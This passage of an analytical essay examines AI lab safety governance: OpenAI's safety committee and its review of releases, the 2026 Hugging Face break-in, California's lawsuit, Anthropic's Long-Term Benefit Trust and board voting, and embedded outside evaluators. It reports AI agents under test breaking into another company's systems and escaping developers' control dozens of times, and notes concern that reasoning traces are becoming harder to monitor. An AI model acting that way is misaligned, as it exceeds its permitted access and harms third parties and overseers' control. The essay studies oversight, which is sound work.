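In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Testifying under oath in *Musk v. Altman* on May 12, 2026, he said that the committee had "sort of formally requested" a delay twice. Many other times, he said, a model was delayed while the committee waited for information or data it had requested before its final review. He also testified that nobody had pushed back.

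Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does something. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant on the power to halt releases because of it, though it found fault with much else. Kolter had some reason to present the committee as effective, since he is a director of one of the organizations Musk was suing, but he was under oath and gave a specific number.

It is still hard to tell how much the two delays hurt OpenAI, because Kolter did not identify the models and OpenAI has not disclosed why they were delayed or for how long. Managers may have put up no resistance because they respect the committee, or because it never asked for a major sacrifice. A month's delay while a rival launched a competing model would show much more about who is in charge than a week's wait for a missing test result, which is easy to accept.

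The informal delays may matter as much as the formal ones. Fund directors can use section 15(c) to get information from the adviser. Kolter's committee seems to have got information in a similar way, by not finishing its review until the data arrived. A director can ask for another test without accusing anybody of building something dangerous, so this is probably the easier way to slow a release.

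### Part-time directors without staff

All the committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit had no chief executive and had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and those it announced were mainly for grants and general operations. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who signed the review, had told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

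At the trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He replied that the company does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The coalition objected that this left out the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. But Taylor was answering a question about research, and it would be wasteful for the nonprofit to build a second research lab. In 2024, OpenAI planned for the committee to talk regularly with the company's safety and security teams, who know the models best.

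This arrangement's weakness is that the committee learns about the company from people whose jobs and promotions the company controls. Fund boards have the same problem, but most can at least hire their own staff and hear directly from a compliance officer.

On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit could do even better, because the company must supply what it reasonably needs and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement. If the committee has no staff, the directors could probably vote to change that, though nearly all of them also sit on the board of the company that would pay.

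The teams the committee relies on have also been changing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its guide to when a model is safe enough to release, was also out of date. In September 2026 the framework, dated April 2025, still did not mention that the committee can halt a release even when the framework's thresholds allow it. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the document.

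### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not released the models involved, so a committee that could only halt releases could not have intervened. The incident raises the question of whether Kolter's committee also has a say over testing.

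The agreement can be read either way on whether the committee could have ordered OpenAI to suspend a test. It lets the committee oversee the company's safety practices in "model development and deployment", and development presumably includes testing. It also provides for an approval right over the company's actions on safety. But the only measure it names is halting the release of models or AI systems. The answer probably depends on the contract that OpenAI has not published.

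Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff made several safety decisions on which they could have consulted the committee. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the dates from OpenAI's reports. Employees noticed unusual activity as early as May. On June 27 the staff handling it linked suspicious activity to a particular test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After a server failed on July 4, OpenAI repaired it and resumed cybersecurity testing on July 7.

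Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this at the time. It could not have known about the attack while it was happening, because OpenAI's managers did not. OpenAI discovered that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face reported the break-in, about a week later by the coalition's account.

If nobody told the committee about the earlier signs, it was in a similar position to Blue Bell's board, which never heard about the positive listeria tests that managers had seen. In its 2024 plan, OpenAI promised the committee briefings on major releases and regular reports on current and future models, but did not mention any duty to alert it promptly when a test goes wrong. If the committee did know about the earlier signs, it would have to explain why testing resumed on July 7.

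Afterward OpenAI gave the committee oversight of its investigation. In August the company paused some training and testing of its next model, Astra, until the work met stricter security requirements. The pause shows that OpenAI will sometimes slow down well before a release. Not For Private Gain credits the pause to the company and does not describe any role for the committee.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the nonprofit and the company as defendants, but no individual director. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators details of all the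 incidents. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and continued to work with Bonta's office. His first point has some basis, since Not For Private Gain acknowledges that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems during tests, although it considers OpenAI's case the most serious.

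Bonta brought the suit under California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, although he could have relied on the October 2025 agreement. A court can therefore rule on the suit without deciding whether the committee did its job. The committee's critics can still ask how many of the 80 incidents Kolter and his colleagues had heard about before the attorney general did.

### A critic joins the committee

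On September 9, 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that faster AI progress might lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. California later used the same words about loss of control in its complaint against OpenAI, attributing them to current and former employees.

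Few boards appoint a director who holds that opinion of their industry. Christiano is also the committee's second member who can read a technical report without a manager to interpret it. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behavior and results they can verify. He was encouraged by how seriously the other members took the risks.

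The appointment also gave the nonprofit a second director who does not sit on the company's board, about seven weeks before the deadline. California's text calls for a "current" nonprofit director to fill that role, which, read strictly, meant someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025. Delaware's summary requires only that two nonprofit directors not sit on the company's board, and OpenAI now meets that requirement. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment satisfied the requirement, but calls it the bare minimum and suspects it was a public relations move during the uproar over Hugging Face.

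The nonprofit's board now has 11 members, and nine of them also sit on the company's board. The overlap is smaller on the committee. It had four members in late 2025, and if none has left since, it now has five, including Christiano. He and Kolter would be the only two who serve solely on the nonprofit's board, and they would still need one of the other three for a majority.

### The letter from three dismissed employees

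In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. About a week later they wrote to the committee and two other OpenAI oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information about new model designs to the press. They said their contacts with outside organizations had been part of their jobs and within the company's norms at the time. Jasmine Wang also described accidentally opening a sensitive email, through access to an executive's inbox that the company had failed to remove, and reporting it within minutes.

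The letter gives one side of an employment dispute, and OpenAI may have had reasons that the three did not know about or would not accept. The dispute still concerns the committee, because Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, which the committee was supposed to oversee, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. The letter also warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, that is a problem for a committee that depends on employees for information, even if every dismissal was justified.

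The three asked for three things:

- OpenAI should keep Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced in November that METR and three other groups would begin such work.
- It should not make its models harder to monitor. Researchers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and the letter argued that this was already becoming less reliable.
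- It should reaffirm that employees may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and explain clearly how they may work with outside safety groups.

The request about monitoring falls within the committee's work on almost any reading, because it concerns how OpenAI develops its models. It is less clear whether dismissing a safety researcher counts among the company's "actions relating to safety and security" that the committee may review. Most companies would call it a personnel matter for managers. Fund boards have a clearer say over the compliance officers who report to them.

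### The first annual report

The agreement also requires the company to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. The restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use that report to define safety and security decisions, explain when the committee had used its authority, and describe the committee's staff and how it learned of incidents. The coalition also wanted to know which directors the board considered independent, and by what standard.

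OpenAI does not appear to have published the report by early December 2026. The agreement sets no exact date for the report and does not specify its contents, so even one published on time could have left most of these questions unanswered. If California decides that OpenAI has broken the agreement, the dispute goes to the San Francisco Superior Court, where the state has already filed its suit over Hugging Face.

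## 2021 to 2026: Anthropic's trust and the directors it appoints

OpenAI gave a committee of its nonprofit's directors the power to halt a release, while Anthropic set up a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no vote on individual models, but they elect most of the company's directors. The trustees cannot hold a financial stake in Anthropic, so people with nothing to gain financially from a release choose most of the board that could stop it. The arrangement is largely untested, because the trust's appointees had made up a majority of the board for less than seven weeks in total when Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026.

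### Why Anthropic created a trust

Anthropic explained why it wanted the trust in 2023, when it set it up in roughly its present form. In an ordinary company, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. A public benefit corporation's directors may weigh the public's interests against profit, but the public cannot make them do so. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company for better terms, but someone harmed by a model they never used cannot. Anthropic thought AI might affect such people on an unprecedented scale before the law adapted.

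Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder". The trust holds Class T stock, which lets it elect directors but gives it no claim on profits. Congress had dealt with the conflict in mutual funds by giving some directors a separate vote. Anthropic instead changed who picks the directors, without changing the votes they have.

The idea for the trust dates from 2021, when Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for an early funding round. The committee was not due to elect any directors until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses. One was John Morley, the Yale professor who, with Quinn Curtis, had argued that fund investors would rather leave than use a board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman confirm in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that they were outside counsel to Anthropic in designing and drafting the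 trust. Their article is a good guide to the original rules, but not an independent assessment of whether those rules work.

### Who the trustees are

The trust has places for five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the original five after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have elected their own successors. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Before appointing anyone, they must notify the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. The original rules also required them to consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views, though they didn't have to follow them.

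The SEC's 2001 rules also let independent fund directors choose their successors, but the adviser had often picked the first directors. At Anthropic, the influence of those first choices has faded quickly, because only one of the original five trustees remains, the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Paul Christiano, another of the five, joined OpenAI's safety committee in 2026.

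The other three trustees in October 2026 were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Bernanke joined that summer, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported Stubbs's appointment five days before Anthropic filed to go public. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, but by October he was no longer a trustee.

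New trustees are less likely to be loyal to the managers, but they know less about the company. Two of the four trustees had served for only a few months when Anthropic was making the largest change to its ownership since its founding.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its membership supports his view, since Christiano was an AI safety researcher and none of the four trustees in October was mainly one. Stubbs comes closest, as a member of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on national security. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, which takes judgment about people more than technical skill. But trustees who can't tell a good safety test from a bad one will struggle to judge whether their directors are asking the right questions.

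Anthropic describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors, and they hold none of its shares. They could still receive a fee for their work, as fund directors do. A trustee who relied on such a fee might be reluctant to risk losing the position, but the other trustees, not Anthropic's managers, decide on reappointment.

### A majority gained and lost

Anthropic phased in the trust's power to elect directors. Under the 2023 plan, the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised set amounts of money. It was to elect a majority within four years. The board later grew to seven, and since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four.

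When Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined Anthropic's board, the company announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) dates the announcement to April 14, 2026. The trust's other appointees were Jay Kreps, a technology executive; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who later worked in the first Trump White House.

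Kreps resigned in May, which left the trust's appointees as three of the six remaining directors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) presumes that Kreps had a conflict of interest and urges the trust to fill the seat. The seat was still empty in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

The trust may also have been slow to take its majority. Longterm Wiki's automated reading of an older charter puts the end of the phase-in at November 2024. If that is right, the trust waited about 17 months before its appointees outnumbered the other directors. Anthropic's managers did not have to resist the trust during that time, because it had not used all its power.

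### Who votes for what after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. That day Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who would get to say no if its commercial interests and its mission collided. Anthropic divides that power among holders of five kinds of stock:

- Class A shares are the ordinary ones that the public can buy. All of them together carry 49.9% of the general vote.
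- Class F is a single share with the other 50.1%. It belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own, pays them nothing, and keeps its percentage however many new shares Anthropic issues.
- Class T is the trust's single share. It elects four of the seven directors but has no part in the general vote.
- Class N shares earn the same profits as Class A but generally have no vote. Zinner reports that Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google 13.4%, both in this form.
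- Class E shares go to employees other than the founders. They carry votes on a few specified matters and no profits.

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders can win it without anyone else's support, although together they own only about a tenth of the company. If most of them can't agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

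Outside investors lost a seat in this change. Before the listing, holders of preferred shares, which investors in private companies usually buy, elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. That seat is now one of the founders' three.

The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven still at the company, and public shareholders would then decide the general vote. The board would also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. An investor who bought enough shares to win every election would still need years to replace the three directors outside the trust's control, and could not fill the trust's four seats because the trust's share has no expiration date.

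A director who wants to delay a model has considerable protection, because neither public investors nor the big technology companies that own Anthropic stock can vote that director out. But Anthropic's suppliers have other means of pressure. Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft all sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, and all five bought stock in a private sale alongside the listing. Their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw some of its financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to influence the company.

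### Four votes against three

On a full board of seven, four votes decide a question. The trust's four directors can therefore hold back a model that the other three want to release, but only if all four vote together.

When one of the trust's seats is empty, the directors it appoints lose their majority, and the same disagreement ends in a three-to-three tie. A resignation left Anthropic in that position from May 2026 until at least late October. As loops explains, the charter Anthropic had as a private company let the chief executive, whom the board is supposed to oversee, break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei was a director, so without such a conflict he could have released a model that half of the board opposed.

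That tie-break may not have survived, because Anthropic adopted a new charter when it listed. Without a tie-break, a tied motion normally fails. A tie would therefore block a model release that needs the board's approval, but not one that managers can make unless the board objects. The trust could avoid such ties by filling its seat.

The exception for conflicts of interest would probably have kept Amodei from breaking a tie over his own dismissal. It would have been less likely to cover a tie over a release, even though a release could affect the value of his shares. Boards usually reserve the term "conflict of interest" for a director with a personal interest that other shareholders don't share. A rule modeled on fund law would exclude him from both votes.

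This arithmetic assumes that the directors vote according to who elected them, which may never happen. The directors the trust elects owe the company the same duties as the other three. They may agree with the founders about nearly everything, either because the founders are right or because the trust chose people who think as the founders do.

### The seat that needs a second approval

The trust can freely fill only three of its four seats. The fourth is for what Anthropic calls a designated director. When the trust appoints someone to that seat, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

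Suppose the trust chooses a researcher who thinks Anthropic should train its next model more slowly. If the committee objects and the employees vote against the candidate, the trust has to propose someone else or leave the seat empty. Until it finds someone they will accept, the trust has three directors and the founders have three, so by objecting they can keep the trust from having a majority.

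Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust's choice of director. Nasdaq would normally require independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt as a controlled company. KSL attributes that status to the trust's power to elect most of the board, so that power also allows a manager to sit on the committee.

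Employees may not be neutral either. Many hold stock that gains value if a model succeeds, and at OpenAI in 2023 more than nine in ten employees threatened to leave after directors dismissed the chief executive. But people who work at Anthropic know its models and managers better than any outsider does. Some presumably took the job because of the company's stated concern with safety, and they might side with the trust. Requiring employees' consent for one seat also makes it harder for a few trustees to remove the company's leaders without warning, as OpenAI's old board was criticized for doing.

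### Would fund law call these directors independent?

Anthropic promises that the trustees have no financial stake in the company. It made no such promise about the directors they choose, either when it introduced the trust in 2023 or when Narasimhan's appointment gave trust-appointed directors a majority on the board. The trustees can therefore appoint directors who own Anthropic shares.

Section 2(a)(19) of the Investment Company Act does not apply to AI companies, but its test is easy to apply to Anthropic's board. The lab takes the place of the adviser because it is the business that profits from the decision under review. The test clearly excludes three of the six directors serving in October 2026.

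Dario and Daniela Amodei fail the test as executives, as close relatives of each other, and as shareholders. Each co-founder owns about 240 million shares, worth about $21 billion at the November 20 closing price of $88.91, so a delay that lowered the price by 1% would cost each of them around $213 million. They have pledged to give away 80% of the shares, which would reduce each one's personal loss to about $43 million. Razavi would almost certainly fail too, since partners in a firm like Spark Capital normally share in the gains on its investments.

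Whether Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan would count as independent under fund law depends mainly on whether they own Anthropic stock. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that companies often pay directors partly in shares, and that this gives directors a reason to favor shareholders. If Anthropic pays the directors appointed by the trust that way, fund law would disqualify all three, because an independent director can't own even one share in the fund's adviser. KSL describes Hastings as Anthropic's lead independent director, but he could own any number of shares and still be independent by Nasdaq's standard.

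Fund law can also be too strict. Hastings is a billionaire, and if he held $1 million of Anthropic stock, a 5% fall would cost him $50,000, which he would hardly notice. The same loss might matter to a director who was not otherwise rich. The statute treats both directors alike because a flat ban is simpler to enforce than a judgment about each director's wealth.

Liddell's and Narasimhan's business ties look manageable by the standards of fund law. Liddell once worked for Microsoft, which now sells computing to Anthropic and owns some of its shares, but he left well before the two-year period that the statute examines. Anthropic would like customers such as Novartis, Narasimhan's main employer, and says it expects health care to be among the areas where AI helps most. Fund law would not normally disqualify Narasimhan merely because Novartis was a customer. A large joint project between the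 two companies would be harder to excuse, because Novartis would then depend on Anthropic's success.

### Who can change or remove the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. Under the 2023 rules, the trustees could change it by agreement with the shareholders or, until the trust could elect a majority of the board, with the directors. If enough shareholders voted for a change, they could make it without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues describe this power as a failsafe that protects shareholders against the trustees. The required share of votes would rise over time, as the company's technology became more powerful and people gained experience with the trust.

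Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes two routes for changing the trust. One required 75% of the voting power at first and later 85%, the figure that people who write about the trust often give. By then, the other route relied partly on 75% of the voting stock that the founders held. Investors with 85% of the votes could have changed the trust over the founders' objections, but the founders' route did not need such broad support.

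The 85% rule comes from an older charter, not the listed company's. Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026, and loops found nothing in the new version that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops concluded that any power to dissolve the trust must lie in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have limited whom the trust could appoint.

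That secrecy drew criticism just before the listing. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque and noted that Anthropic had not disclosed the terms that govern it. The criticism was fair, because Anthropic was asking investors and the public to rely on a safeguard without being able to check how easily someone could remove it.

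After reading the registration statement that Anthropic filed in October, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' role comes from their Class E shares, which earn nothing and give them no say in ordinary business but let them vote on a few questions about the company's structure. If Mowshowitz is right, neither the founders nor the employees can overrule the trust alone, and outside investors can't do it unless the insiders agree.

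This addresses an older worry that a hostile investor might buy enough stock to abolish the trust and then push for faster releases, since such an investor would now have to win over the founders and the staff. But it leaves the trust weakest in the situation it was meant for, when managers and employees both want to release a model that the trustees think is too dangerous. OpenAI's safety committee is somewhat better protected, because its agreement with California ends only if the attorney general also consents.

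The rules for enforcing the trust also favor the company and its investors. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which serves a goal instead of named people, and Delaware law allows the terms of such a trust to specify who may enforce it. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's trust can be enforced by the company itself and by groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. Investors who lost money could sue a trustee for being too hard on the company, but nobody outside the company and its investors has a matching right to sue a trustee for being too easy on it.

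### What trustees and directors see before a release

Anthropic tells investors that the trustees have no authority over its strategy or daily management. Popular AI concludes from this that the trustees' influence comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice. The trust could block a model release only indirectly, if the directors it chose voted to stop it, although the Wall Street Journal article describes the trust as able to block important decisions.

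The trustees' original agreement with Anthropic let them request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company could refuse, for example, to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. Neither exception would be a convincing reason to withhold a model's safety tests. Section 15(c) gives fund directors a similar right. Both rights are limited because people can't ask for a test's results unless they know the test exists.

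Anthropic must also warn the trust before it takes certain major steps. The examples in loops are handing over a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring most of the company's shares. Anthropic has covered the release of models to customers separately, in its safety policy. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model was safe enough to deploy. They had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the trust before going ahead, but neither body had to approve it. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

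The board now has a safety and risk committee, which Blue Bell and Boeing lacked when their products killed people. In October 2026 its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust had appointed. Neither was an Anthropic manager. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, so he is used to keeping a profitable product off the market until the evidence is good enough. In the drug industry, however, a regulator can refuse approval, whereas at Anthropic he would have to help make that decision himself, about a technology in which he is not a specialist.

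### What the trust has changed so far

The trust's most visible work is appointing directors, which has given Anthropic a board on which managers are a minority. The trust has also contributed a commentary to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its own progress. Trustees can use the commentary to criticize the company in public without removing anyone. But Anthropic chose the five goals it assesses itself against, and experts who spoke to the Associated Press thought the company had wide leeway to decide how to judge whether it benefits society.

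The best-known case in which the trustees may have affected a model is Mythos, which Anthropic released only to selected users in 2026 because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The trustees reportedly advised the company on limiting it. If so, they took part in a safety decision that kept a valuable product from most customers. But managers had strong reasons of their own to be careful with a model that could help attackers, and the reports do not show that the trustees changed the managers' minds. The case is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the two groups disagreed.

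Anthropic's defenders can point out that disagreement should be rare. The company argued in 2023 that safety and commercial success usually support each other, because it needs revenue to build the models it studies and must be a serious competitor to influence how others behave. It did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. The trust was meant for extreme cases, to give leaders a reason to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting being first above everything else.

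The listing has made such caution financially easier. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the sale of shares, and delaying one new model for a month would not threaten its survival. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. A delay would cost it only part of a month's revenue, because customers could go on using the old models, and even a whole month's revenue is less than 5% of the proceeds. The company could not stop selling for long, however, because it owes about $70.7 billion on its contracts in the year from September 30, mostly for computing.

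The larger fear is falling behind competitors. Mowshowitz interprets the registration statement to mean that Anthropic will slow the development of frontier models only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic's business plan also relies on using AI to build better AI faster, and the company warns that rivals will win if it fails at this. A director who accepts that argument could in good faith vote against a delay that Anthropic can easily afford, because a less careful company might otherwise take the lead.

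Trustees who rejected the argument could replace directors who accepted it. They can dismiss three of the four directors they appoint at any time, but removing the fourth, the designated director, would require the nominating committee's approval or the employees' votes. No other outside body at a frontier lab has quite this much power over directors, and it gives the trust's appointees a reason to take safety seriously even if they own shares. However, replacing directors is a slow way to stop a particular model. The trustees would have to learn of the danger, agree among themselves, and find and seat new directors before a release that might be only days away.

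## Applying the 1970 rules to the release of an AI model

Anthropic's trustees might need weeks to replace directors who support a dangerous release. Under fund law, the non-interested directors can act faster because they vote on the adviser's contract itself and can block it. A legislature could copy that rule by requiring a separate vote of a lab's non-interested directors before the lab releases a model.

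Suppose a lab has nine directors. Its chief executive, president and chief scientist hold three of the seats, and a partner in a venture capital firm that owns part of the lab holds a fourth. The board calls the other five independent:

- the chief executive of a software company that builds its products on the lab's models
- an executive of a company that sells the lab computing capacity
- a retired banker who owns $2 million of the lab's shares
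- a professor of computer security
- a former judge

As described earlier, the lab can either release a model with ambiguous test results now or wait a month, at a cost of $1 billion, while a rival releases its own.

### Who may vote

If the lab is treated as the adviser, section 2(a)(19) disqualifies the banker as an independent director, because owning a single share in the lab is enough. The banker would lose $20,000 if the share price fell 1%.

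The supplier's executive is harder to remove. Under fund law, excluding a director over a business tie requires an SEC order, which cannot take effect for at least 60 days, and the model would be out by then. A release rule would have to settle each director's status in advance, and someone other than the lab's board should make that decision. No regulator does this for AI companies, so boards judge their own members' independence, as OpenAI's does.

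The chief executive of a software company that is a customer of the lab would probably pass the fund test. An ordinary customer of an adviser's brokerage arm gains nothing when the fund pays a higher fee, so there is little reason to disqualify customers. But the software company gains when the lab releases a better model early, because its own products improve. To follow the purpose of the 1970 test and not just its wording, a legislature would have to disqualify people who gain from the release, even if the lab pays them nothing. It would also need a threshold to avoid disqualifying a professor with a $20 subscription.

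That leaves the professor and the judge as the only non-interested directors, or 22% of the nine-person board. Section 10(a) would require at least four. The lab could replace two of the other seven directors with people without ties, or add three such people and have five out of twelve. It would have to replace three to reach the majority that the SEC later required of most funds.

### How the vote would run

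Until the lab finds more directors without ties, the professor and the judge are its only non-interested directors. The full board votes as usual, but the release also needs a majority of the non-interested directors, so both of them must vote yes. If the judge votes no and the other eight directors vote yes, the release fails. It also fails if the judge misses the meeting, because section 15(c) requires a majority of the non-interested directors in office, not just of those present.

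If the lab instead keeps its own definition of independence, five directors have the separate vote, and three of them are enough to approve the release. The customer, the supplier and the shareholder could then approve it over the objections of the only two directors who gain nothing from it. The directors and the voting rule are the same in both cases, so a lab that can choose the definition has little need to oppose the rule.

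In one respect, the veto would be easier to use at a lab than at a fund. Fund directors who refuse to renew a contract may leave the fund with no lawful manager. The lab can keep selling its existing models while the professor and the judge wait for another test, so a refusal would cost it money but not threaten its survival. The two could also approve the release on conditions, such as blocking certain requests or starting with a few hundred customers.

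Managers would look for ways around the vote, perhaps by calling the new model an update or a preview for selected partners. An adviser can't avoid section 15(c) by renaming its contract, because the Act covers anyone who manages a fund's money for pay. A release rule would need a similarly broad trigger. It might require a vote before anyone outside the company gets access to a model more capable than the last one the directors approved.

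Managers could also keep asking until the judge gives in, or find a more agreeable judge. The SEC's rule that independent directors nominate their own successors would help with replacements, but not if shareholders can remove a director at any time. These directors would need the kind of protection against removal that Meta's privacy committee has.

### What the two directors would need to read

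Applied to a release, the section 15(c) duties to request, evaluate and supply information would mean that managers could not defend themselves by saying that nobody asked for the bad test results, and directors could not say that nobody offered them. The professor and the judge would need at least these papers, in time to read them:

- the results of every test for dangerous abilities, and a list of the tests the staff skipped, with reasons
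- a log of incidents during training and internal use
- the results of attempts to get around the model's safeguards
- any written disagreement from employees or outside experts
- an estimate of what a delay would cost the public as well as the company
- a plan for restricting or withdrawing the model, with the warning signs that would trigger it

The disagreements may be the most useful item. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A director told only that the risk was low would miss the dispute over the threshold, which is the part that calls for a decision.

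METR could write that review only because Anthropic gave it information that outsiders normally can't see. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let assessors work inside their companies. No law on fund boards requires an adviser to do this.

### Anthropic's assessors

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. It decided instead to show the material to outsiders, who would publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company also gave the six METR employees equipment and office space.

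METR's first assessment under high access took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

Anthropic gave up any right to veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in categories the two agreed on beforehand, such as customer data and details of how its models work. Although these categories may be narrow, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and list, in general terms, the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

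Anthropic explained that it made the redactions because the material could help other AI developers catch up. That is a reasonable basis for withholding the material from the public, but not from the company's own directors, who must already protect its secrets.

### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI's arrangement is better on that point, at least in one of its four pilots. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can take complaints about access or redactions directly to the committee. The hypothetical professor and judge would want both rights for their own assessor.

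The other terms are more restrictive. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December 2026, to examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access, though Transluce may publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. Like METR at Anthropic, Transluce takes no payment.

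Apollo Research, which studies whether models act against their developers' intentions, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. Under Apollo's conditions, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

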